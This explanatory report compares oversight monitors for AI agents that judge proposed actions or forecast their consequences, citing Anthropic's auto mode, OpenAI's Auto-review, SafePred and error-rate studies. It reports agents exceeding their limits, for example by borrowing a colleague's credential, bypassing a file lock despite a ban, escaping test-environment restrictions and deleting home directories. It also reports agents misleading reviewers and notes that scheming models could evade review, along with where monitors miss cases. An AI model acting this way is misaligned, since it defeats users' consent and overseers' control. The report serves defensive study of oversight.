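# Should AI oversight monitors judge proposed actions or their predicted consequences?

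## What an agent monitor sees and what it decides

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. It reads the result of each action before taking the next. Some actions do irreversible damage, so developers often pair the agent with a monitor, a separate system that judges what the agent does. Many papers call this a "guardrail". A monitor can judge the proposed action, its predicted consequences, or its actual result after it has run. Working versions of all three exist, and their builders disagree about which judgement should determine whether an action goes ahead.

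The older way to oversee an agent is to ask the user to approve its actions, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve so many requests stop paying close attention to them. When an automated monitor replaces the user, someone has to specify what it reads and what it returns, which could stay vague when a person approved the actions.

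### The agent loop and the places to step in

An agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings and proposes an action, the software around it executes the action, and the agent observes again. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for this loop. The agent has a task $e$. At step $t$ it reads an observation $o_t$, such as the output of its last command, and proposes an action $a_t$. The history $\mathcal{H}_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains everything before that proposal. This report adds the symbol $s_t$ for the full state of the environment, including every file on the disk and every account balance. The agent and the monitor each observe only part of that state.

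A monitor can intervene as early as the point between an agent's proposal and its execution, stopping the action before it has any effect. In the simplest version, which Xu (2026) formalizes in *The Oversight Gap*, the monitor is a function that takes a record of what happened and returns "approve" or "block". Lin and colleagues add a middle verdict, "hold", which interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. Some products run checks both before and after execution. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, applies guardrails when the agent calls a tool and again when the tool responds (*guardscope*, 2026).

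A monitor can also review a session as it unfolds and pause it. OpenAI built one after an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, got around the restrictions on its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when this monitor pauses a session it alerts the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

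The last option is to review the session after the task ends. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports on a system that reads finished sessions and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. This review comes too late to prevent harm in that session, but it can still help with repair. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, lists debugging, audit and recovery as the purposes of checking after execution.

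### One command and four monitors

Suppose a user tells an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds one named `/data/old` that takes up 400 gigabytes, and proposes to delete it. The delete command is the same whether the directory holds leftover scratch files or the only copy of the company's backups.

The example is invented but plausible. Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents includes a case where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches (lines of work in a shared code repository).

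**An action monitor** takes the proposed action, a set of rules $R$ and the user's authorisation $U$, meaning the set of actions the user has permitted, whether stated or fairly implied by the request. It returns "allow" or "block":

$$\text{block } a_t \text{ if } a_t \text{ breaks a rule in } R \text{, or if } a_t \notin U$$

Nearly all the difficulty lies in $U$, because users rarely spell out what they permit. In the disk-space case, the monitor reads the request and the delete command. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code receives little more than that. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' outputs. Under its rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches. A monitor with those rules would probably block the deletion of `/data/old` too, because the user never named the directory. It would do so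 whether the directory held scratch files or backups, because its input would be the same in both cases. Whether that is a defect depends on what the monitor is for. If its job is to keep the agent within what the user permitted, the contents of the directory may not matter much.

**A forecast monitor** relies on a world model, a model that predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action. The world model assigns a probability to each possible next state $s'$. The monitor multiplies each probability by the harm $H(s')$ in that state, adds up the products, and blocks the action if the total exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

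$$\text{block } a_t \text{ if } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, H(s') > \lambda$$

In a hypothetical example, losing the only backups counts as 1,000 units of harm, losing scratch files counts as zero, and the blocking threshold is 10. If the world model assigns a 5% probability to the directory holding the only backups, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the monitor blocks the command. If the monitor also has a file listing full of names ending in `.tmp`, the probability might drop to 0.5%. The expected harm is then 5, and the monitor allows the command. The decision therefore depends on what the world model can infer about the directory's contents.

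Forecast monitors built from language models rarely calculate this sum explicitly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that receives the context, the candidate action and the safety constraints. It returns a yes-or-no prediction of risk, a list of the constraints it expects the agent to violate, and a written rationale. A gate then admits the action or sends it back to the agent for revision. The paper distinguishes this arrangement from a weaker one that cannot block actions, because the agent reads the forecast but can ignore it.

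A forecast also has a horizon, the number of steps ahead that it reaches. Deleting the backups does no harm until weeks later, when a disk fails and someone tries to restore the data. A monitor with a horizon of one step can catch the problem with the deletion only if its measure of harm counts missing backups as bad.

**An outcome monitor** needs no probabilities, because it examines the state that the action in fact produced:

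$$\text{reject } a_t \text{ if } H(s_{t+1}) > \lambda$$

A monitor's options for rejecting an action depend on where the action ran. If the agent deletes `/data/old` in a test copy of the server, the monitor can compare the disk before and after, see that `backup-2026-11.tar` is gone, and block the command from running on the real machine. If the command has already run on the real machine, the same comparison shows the same loss, but the monitor can only raise an alarm or undo the change, if it can be undone. Neither comparison shows whether the missing files were the only backups. To find that out, the monitor would have to check the company's other servers.

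**A trajectory monitor** takes the task, the history and the proposed action together and returns a risk score $\rho$ for the whole sequence so far:

$$\text{pause or block if } \rho(e, \mathcal{H}_t, a_t) > \lambda$$

Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to the folder. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. In the disk-space case, the history might show that the agent had moved the backups into `/data/old` an hour earlier to tidy another directory. A monitor that reads this step has good reason to stop the deletion.

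The trajectory monitor differs from the other kinds in how much it reads, so it is easy to combine with them. A developer can use the history as evidence of what the user authorised, or as input to a forecast. *DreamGuard*, Lin and colleagues' system, compresses the history into a running summary and predicts the next state from it. It then scores immediate hazard and the risk accumulated over the task separately. A high hazard score triggers a block, and a high combined score triggers a hold.

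### Error rates when harm is rare

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, whether it judges actions or their predicted consequences. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful actions it catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. Moving the threshold for blocking or flagging an action usually makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common.

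An operator can't judge from these rates alone how far to trust an alarm. That depends on precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and precision depends on how common harm is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic measured that false-positive rate for its deployed monitor on real traffic; the other numbers are illustrative.

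| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 |

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and raises about 40 false alarms. Its precision is 9 / 49, or roughly 18%, so more than four alarms in five are false. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of harmful actions (the base rate),

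$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Plain accuracy is close to useless here, because a monitor that approves everything gets 99.9% of its decisions right, while the monitor in the table gets 99.6% right. Xu instead uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases approved. On that measure, the monitor in the table scores about 95%, and the one that approves everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

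Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. The same is true of the numbers above, where perfect recall would raise precision only from 18% to 20%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 31%.

How often harm occurs in practice is uncertain, and a monitor's precision depends heavily on that rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, reports a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. The judge's precision is about 60% at the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, but would be below 2% at the one-in-a-thousand rate of the worked example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a base rate of 8%, based on the share of user requests that are malicious, which it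 acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. A session can contain many actions, so a monitor that judges every action would probably find such cases in well below 2% of the actions it sees.

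A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless actions it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector of agents that an attacker had taken over. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. It flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless trajectories but 39% of the difficult harmless ones, called "hard negatives". Deleting a directory of scratch files is plausibly a hard negative, since it looks just like deleting the backups. A false-positive rate measured on routine file edits would be a poor estimate of how often a monitor wrongly flags such a deletion.

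False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless action with probability $f$, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ actions is $1-(1-f)^n$. If $f$ is 0.4% and the task has 200 actions, that chance is about 55%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the chance slightly. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of harmless tool calls and found at least one flag in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent.

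How much a monitor's false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If the first flag halted the whole task, the monitor would be unusable for long jobs. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. It stops the agent and turns to a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Sending every flag to a person risks the same fatigue that made manual approval unreliable. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors concerned safe trajectories.

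A miss can be much worse than a false alarm, though. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which covers monitors for agents that carry out authorised hacking tests, points out that a miss lets a violation run, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human. The balance is different for review after the fact. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found that AI reviewers of agent logs were poorly suited to catching nearly every bad case, because they raised too many false alarms, but were very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

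### Which judgement decides

Few deployed systems judge only proposed actions or only predicted consequences. Anthropic tells its action monitor to evaluate a command's real-world impact as well as its text, which requires some forecasting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely impact. OpenAI uses several layers of oversight for its internal agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes (closed-off environments in which an agent can do only limited damage)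 and safeguards that block actions outright.

So the disagreement is about which judgement should prevail when two conflict, and the disk-space example produces conflicts in both directions. Suppose the user had written "delete `/data/old`", forgetting that the backups were there. The action is plainly authorised, but a monitor that forecasts well would predict that it will destroy something irreplaceable. Or suppose the user had asked only for a report on disk usage, and the agent proposed to delete a directory that certainly held only scratch files. The monitor would predict no harm, but the user never authorised the deletion.

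## The case for judging the proposed action

An action monitor settles both conflicts in the disk-space example by checking what the user permitted. It allows the deletion that the user ordered and blocks the one that the user never requested. Both decisions make sense if an agent should do what its user authorised and no more, though they look odd to someone who cares only about damage. The approach is also practical because the monitor already has the proposed command, people can read the rules in advance, and most checks take little computation.

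### Overreach without damage

Coding agents often overreach while trying to help. Lim and Neo (2026) call this overeagerness in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They define it as surprising and sometimes reckless actions that pursue the user's goal but go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. They cite a case in which a user asked an OpenAI model only to keep a job running, and the model copied access tokens to a remote machine so that it could restart the job, which had stalled.

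*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless tasks, treats steps the user never sanctioned as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can take them and still finish the job competently. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that any step can exceed the authorisation while the task still passes as complete. Someone who checks only the finished work may never learn of the unauthorised step.

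Lim and Neo built a test in which an agent can exceed its authority and leave almost no trace in the finished work. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a second model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to push code to a shared repository. The repository rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. If the agent borrows it, the code ends up where the user wanted it, but the push carries the colleague's identity, which the user had no authority to permit. The three models in the study borrowed the credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions.

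Most overreach in the study was mild. On a ten-point scale of overeagerness, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about 70% of runs got the lowest score. A monitor that checked only for damage would flag almost none of this overreach, so anyone defending action monitors has to explain why mild overreach matters.

One reason to judge the action itself is that users know things that neither the agent nor the monitor can see. Scratch files may belong to someone halfway through an experiment, or the company's lawyers may have told everyone to delete nothing this month. A user can withhold permission without explaining any of that. It is also hard to hold users accountable for actions they neither chose nor could have expected. Finally, overreach that does no harm is evidence of how an agent will act later. An agent that borrows a colleague's credential harmlessly will probably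 also borrow one in a case where doing so causes harm.

Telling an agent its limits helps, but not reliably. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in a benchmark of Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of the authorised scope from the prompt raised the rate of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement rather than working out the limits from the task. Few real users write such a statement. An explicit ban can also fail, as in Lim and Neo's tests, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept bypassing a file lock after the project's instructions prohibited it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely. A separate monitor can enforce the limit on all three models.

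The argument's weak point is that authorisation is vague. Someone who asks "why is this slow?" may be delighted to find it fixed. Lim and Neo count a change made in reply to such a question as overreach, and Anthropic's rules for its monitor likewise treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. This strict reading is a small inconvenience for a user at the keyboard, who has to send one more message, but a much larger one when the agent is working overnight with nobody to ask.

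### Rules that people can read

Some of an action monitor's rules are simple enough to run as ordinary code. In describing how its staff use its coding agent Codex, OpenAI (2026) includes a rule that lets the agent view and list code-review requests without approval. A rule like this takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time. An administrator can see what it permits without testing it.

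Few of the security rules that developers write fit this form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines such rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads. Using an automated classifier, the paper estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls could express 16.6% of them, but labels from human annotators supported only a lower figure. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and matching patterns in commands or file paths doesn't reveal that.

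Anthropic's monitor is a language model that applies rules Anthropic has written in ordinary prose, which users can print, add to or replace. Hard denials, such as the rule against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Soft denials cover destructive actions, and either a listed exception or an explicit instruction from the user can lift them. The instruction has to describe the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

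People who can read a monitor's rules may still be unable to predict its verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues concede that OpenAI's reviewer gives up the determinism of traditional security systems in exchange for expressiveness. But when a prose rule leads to a bad decision, someone can find the rule and rewrite it.

Rules about actions can also handle some uncertainty without a forecast. Suppose an agent proposes to delete everything under a path stored in a variable, and the monitor can't tell what the variable holds. A monitor that forecasts consequences would have to estimate how likely each possible value is. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the monitor blocks the command until the agent writes out the literal path or the user names it. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports of its model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said, in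 a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the model had usually tried to redefine the variable that holds the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. These deletions happened most often when users had switched off both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer. A literal path in the command would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

### An early version from 2023

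Language models have been judging agents' actions in this way for several years. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) describe AgentMonitor, which they built to test agents on the open internet. Just before an agent accessed the web or the file system, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored the proposed action for safety from 0 to 100. The run stopped if the score fell below a threshold, and 68 worked best in tuning.

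Researchers tested AgentMonitor on transcripts of real agent runs. They assumed the transcripts were safe, then replaced 30% of the outputs with unsafe or off-task ones written by hand. AgentMonitor caught 98.3% of the planted outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct.

The precision depends heavily on the 30% share of harmful actions. The figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%, so if only one action in a thousand were harmful, about 1% of the alarms would be correct. A monitor with that many false alarms could supervise a test run but would be intolerable in a product that people use all day.

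### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026, runs each action through a fixed sequence of checks, and most actions never reach a language model.

The sequence begins with an allowlist. Anthropic lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, without further review. Users can add rules, but auto mode suspends any broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Many people had allowed every command beginning with `python`, for instance, and keeping that rule would hide the most dangerous commands from the monitor.

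Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked. Anthropic reasons that the user can review them later through version control. Every other action goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block it. These actions include shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

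Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, then makes the final decision. Only actions flagged in the first stage go through this longer reasoning, and the model can reuse most of its earlier computation because the two prompts are identical up to the last instruction.

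The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. By default, only the current code repository counts as trusted, but an organisation can add its own servers and storage. The classifier checks the action against the block rules, then looks for exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

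Anthropic keeps the agent's prose out of the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue its way past the check, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. A separate probe scans the outputs before the agent reads them.

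When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. By contrast, Naihin and colleagues found in 2023 that removing the agent's previous response hurt AgentMonitor more than any other change, mostly by adding false alarms. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't settle how much of the agent's own account a monitor should read.

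If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine without the tool outputs whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection.

Authorisation also gets lost when one agent delegates work to another. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks just like a request from the user, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

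### Misses that concerned consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published its own error rates for the system on three sets of test cases. The first set was 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, many of them obfuscated.

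| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so comparing the two rows shows what the second stage contributes. It overturns about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, since 0.4 / 8.5 is about 5%. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If one action in a thousand is overeager, the second stage raises the share of flagged actions that are overeager from about 1% to about 17%.

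The 17% comes from a small sample, roughly nine misses in 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 9% to about 30%. Anthropic says the sample is small because such cases are hard to collect, since an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but misjudged whether the user had approved it. A user might have written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, or might have approved one similar action earlier. The classifier treated this as approval without checking whether it covered the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its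 drawbacks.

A better forecast wouldn't have prevented most of these misses, because the classifier had already identified the action as dangerous. It needed a better account of what the user had agreed to. But the misses also show that authorisation is hard to judge even when the monitor can see the user's own words, which weakens the claim that judging the action is the easy option.

Anthropic's current rules define consent narrowly. An approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. Restrictions apply more broadly. "Don't push" blocks every matching action until the user withdraws it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds restrictions by rereading the conversation, so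 one can be lost if the software compresses a long conversation and drops the message containing it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The prompts led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

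Part of the shortfall arose because the classifier never saw edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up leftover build files and similar artefacts.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did see, missing 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocking 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Its balanced accuracy was about 49%, no better than chance. Ji and colleagues chose these cases because they were ambiguous, so the figures don't contradict Anthropic's results on ordinary traffic. But they suggest that the classifier had little ability to tell authorised from unauthorised actions when the wording alone didn't make the difference clear. The test dates from April 2026,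 before Anthropic changed the underlying model.

### Approval fatigue

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so its errors should be compared with that person's. Anthropic, which sells the product, published figures for this comparison in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% Anthropic reported in March.

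For the main study, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the testers didn't know what the study was measuring. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

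Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so having a tired person review the commands the monitor allowed would have added almost nothing.

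Testers grew fatigued within sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

People give more attention to whole plans than to single permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single prompts. This gap suggests that frequent small requests wear people down, and that their attention is better used on fewer, larger decisions. It doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans, since a user can also reject a plan because it is clumsy or aimed at the wrong problem.

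Many users also avoid the permission prompts, so for them the realistic alternative to an imperfect monitor is having no monitor. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

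The tester study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, since the testers had nothing to lose. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the comparison doesn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have refused.

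Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other respects, and a language model graded the sessions.

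Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which worries him more than accidents do.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. It argues that the monitor works better than the inattentive approval most prompts get. The published figures strongly support that claim, but they don't show that the monitor works better than a careful reviewer.

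### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review system for Codex starts from a sandbox, in which the operating system confines the agent to its working folder and blocks network access by default. The agent acts without review within those limits. It asks for permission to do anything beyond them, such as reaching a website or writing to a file elsewhere, and a second agent answers in place of the user.

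Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user had to answer 3 requests instead of 720.

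The snapshot shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions, but not how many of its 713 approvals were mistakes. Auto-review's headline approval rate of 99.1% comes from a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. If users approve nearly everything, agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgement.

The recall tests are more informative, although they use synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection. The second figure covers running hostile code, exposing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletion and tampering, but OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer caught 96.1% of trajectories on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, which counts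 a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would refuse any one of its actions.

Auto-review receives more information than auto mode does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is given the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the disk-space example, it could use the directory listing that Anthropic removes. But any hostile text in those outputs also reaches the reviewer.

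Its decision rule also gives authorisation a smaller role. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sorts requests by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them, and the reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. Authorisation decides only the cases in between. Leaving aside the policy's specific prohibitions, and writing $U$ again for what the user has authorised, the rule is

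$$\text{allow } a_t \text{ if } \text{risk}(a_t) \le \text{medium}, \text{ or if } \text{risk}(a_t) = \text{high and } a_t \in U$$

An unauthorised action can therefore pass if the reviewer thinks it unlikely to do much harm. For example, Auto-review might well let an agent delete plainly worthless scratch files when the user had asked only for a report. By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session unless the user has asked for it. Auto mode is much closer to the argument from authorisation, though the two systems look similar from outside.

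When the reviewer refuses an action, OpenAI tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround. The user can overrule the refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry also goes through review. The reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found cases in which the agent could mislead the reviewer into approving an action. The reviewer also offers no protection against scheming, where a model hides its aims, because a scheming model could make a harmless-looking request or do its work inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for scheming, and OpenAI has since turned to monitoring whole trajectories for its long-running agents.

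### The forecasts inside an action monitor

Judging a proposed action can still require forecasting its consequences. Both companies tell their monitors to consider what an action will do, and in 2023 Naihin and colleagues already wanted AgentMonitor to predict and prevent irreversible harm.

Much of this prediction consists of working out what the command means. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier has to judge the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats the chain as one action. In these cases, a careful reader can find the answer in the text without knowing anything about the machine. Similarly, the reader can tell that the delete command removes `/data/old` without knowing what the directory contains.

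The text of the command isn't enough to tell whether the deletion matters. For that, the classifier relies on its block rules. Someone at Anthropic decided in advance that force-pushes and mass deletions tend to cause serious losses, and wrote that judgement into the rules so that the classifier wouldn't have to make it afresh each time. This takes little computation, and it lets people inspect and argue about the prediction. But the prediction is about force-pushes or deletions in general, so it may not hold in an unusual case.

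Anthropic improved its classifier mainly by giving it context about the environment that the command itself doesn't contain, including whether a repository is public and whether the command would discard unsaved work. The improvements were a response to two weeks of testing in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Anthropic never had access to.

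A defender of action monitors can accept all this and still put authorisation first. Facts about the environment help to establish what the agent is really proposing, and the user's permission then decides whether it may go ahead. Auto mode handles destructive actions in roughly this way. It blocks an action when it predicts harm, and a specific instruction from the user lifts the block. But the user may give that instruction without knowing or remembering something important. The user who wrote "delete `/data/old`" had forgotten about the backups, and a monitor that checks only for an instruction will allow the mistake.

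## The case for judging consequences forecast by a language model

A forecast monitor might have caught the mistake about the backups, even though the user had ordered the deletion. The case for such monitors rests on actions like this one, which look reasonable when an agent proposes them but cause harm later.

Many forecast monitors rely on a language world model, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines as one that generates the agent's next observation as text.

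### Damage that comes later

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up the programming language Python for a project. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which would give the project its own copy of Python. The agent changes the Python version that the whole machine uses, and the project's code runs. But the change breaks package managers and other critical services that depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

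Chen and colleagues separate immediate risks, such as clicking on a phishing link, from delayed ones, such as clearing logs that an auditor will need. An action monitor can handle many immediate risks because the danger is visible in the action or on the screen. The Python change is harder for it to judge. The user wanted a working project, and changing the Python version is an ordinary way to get one, so it is unclear whether the request covers the change. The change also breaks no rule unless someone thought to write one about the system's copy of Python.

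Someone could easily write that rule now, and action monitors do improve in this way, but there are too many slow ways to break a computer for anyone to list them in advance. A language model may know enough about package managers to recognise the danger without a specific rule.

Some delayed harms come from actions that no sensible rule would forbid. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that configures the game engine Unity to compute lighting on a graphics card. Later, the agent plans to install a newer graphics driver so that it can train a model, but the new driver would break the lighting setup. Driver updates are routine, and this one is harmful only because of the earlier configuration, so the monitor has to connect the two before the update runs.

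As with the forgotten backups, the user's permission settles little here, since someone who approves the driver update probably hasn't thought about the lighting.

### How SafePred reaches a verdict

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts the constraints from an organisation's safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds its own general policy that every action must be a meaningful step towards the user's goal.

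The world model is a language model with a long prompt. For each proposed action, it receives a text description of the current screen, the action, the user's task, the policies, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps. It then works through the following stages in a single response:

1. **Short-term prediction.** It describes what will change on the screen, such as a new window, edited text or a different permission setting.
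2. **Long-term prediction.** It describes how the action will affect the rest of the task. The action might advance the task, create an obstacle that the agent can't undo, or lead away from what the user wanted.
3. **Policy matching.** It lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why.
4. **Guidance.** If there is a violation, it explains what would go wrong and suggests an alternative.

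A fixed rule $\phi$ converts the list of violated policies, $V_t$, into a risk score. SafePred returns the action to the agent if the score exceeds the threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{return } a_t \text{ for revision if } \phi(V_t) > \lambda$$

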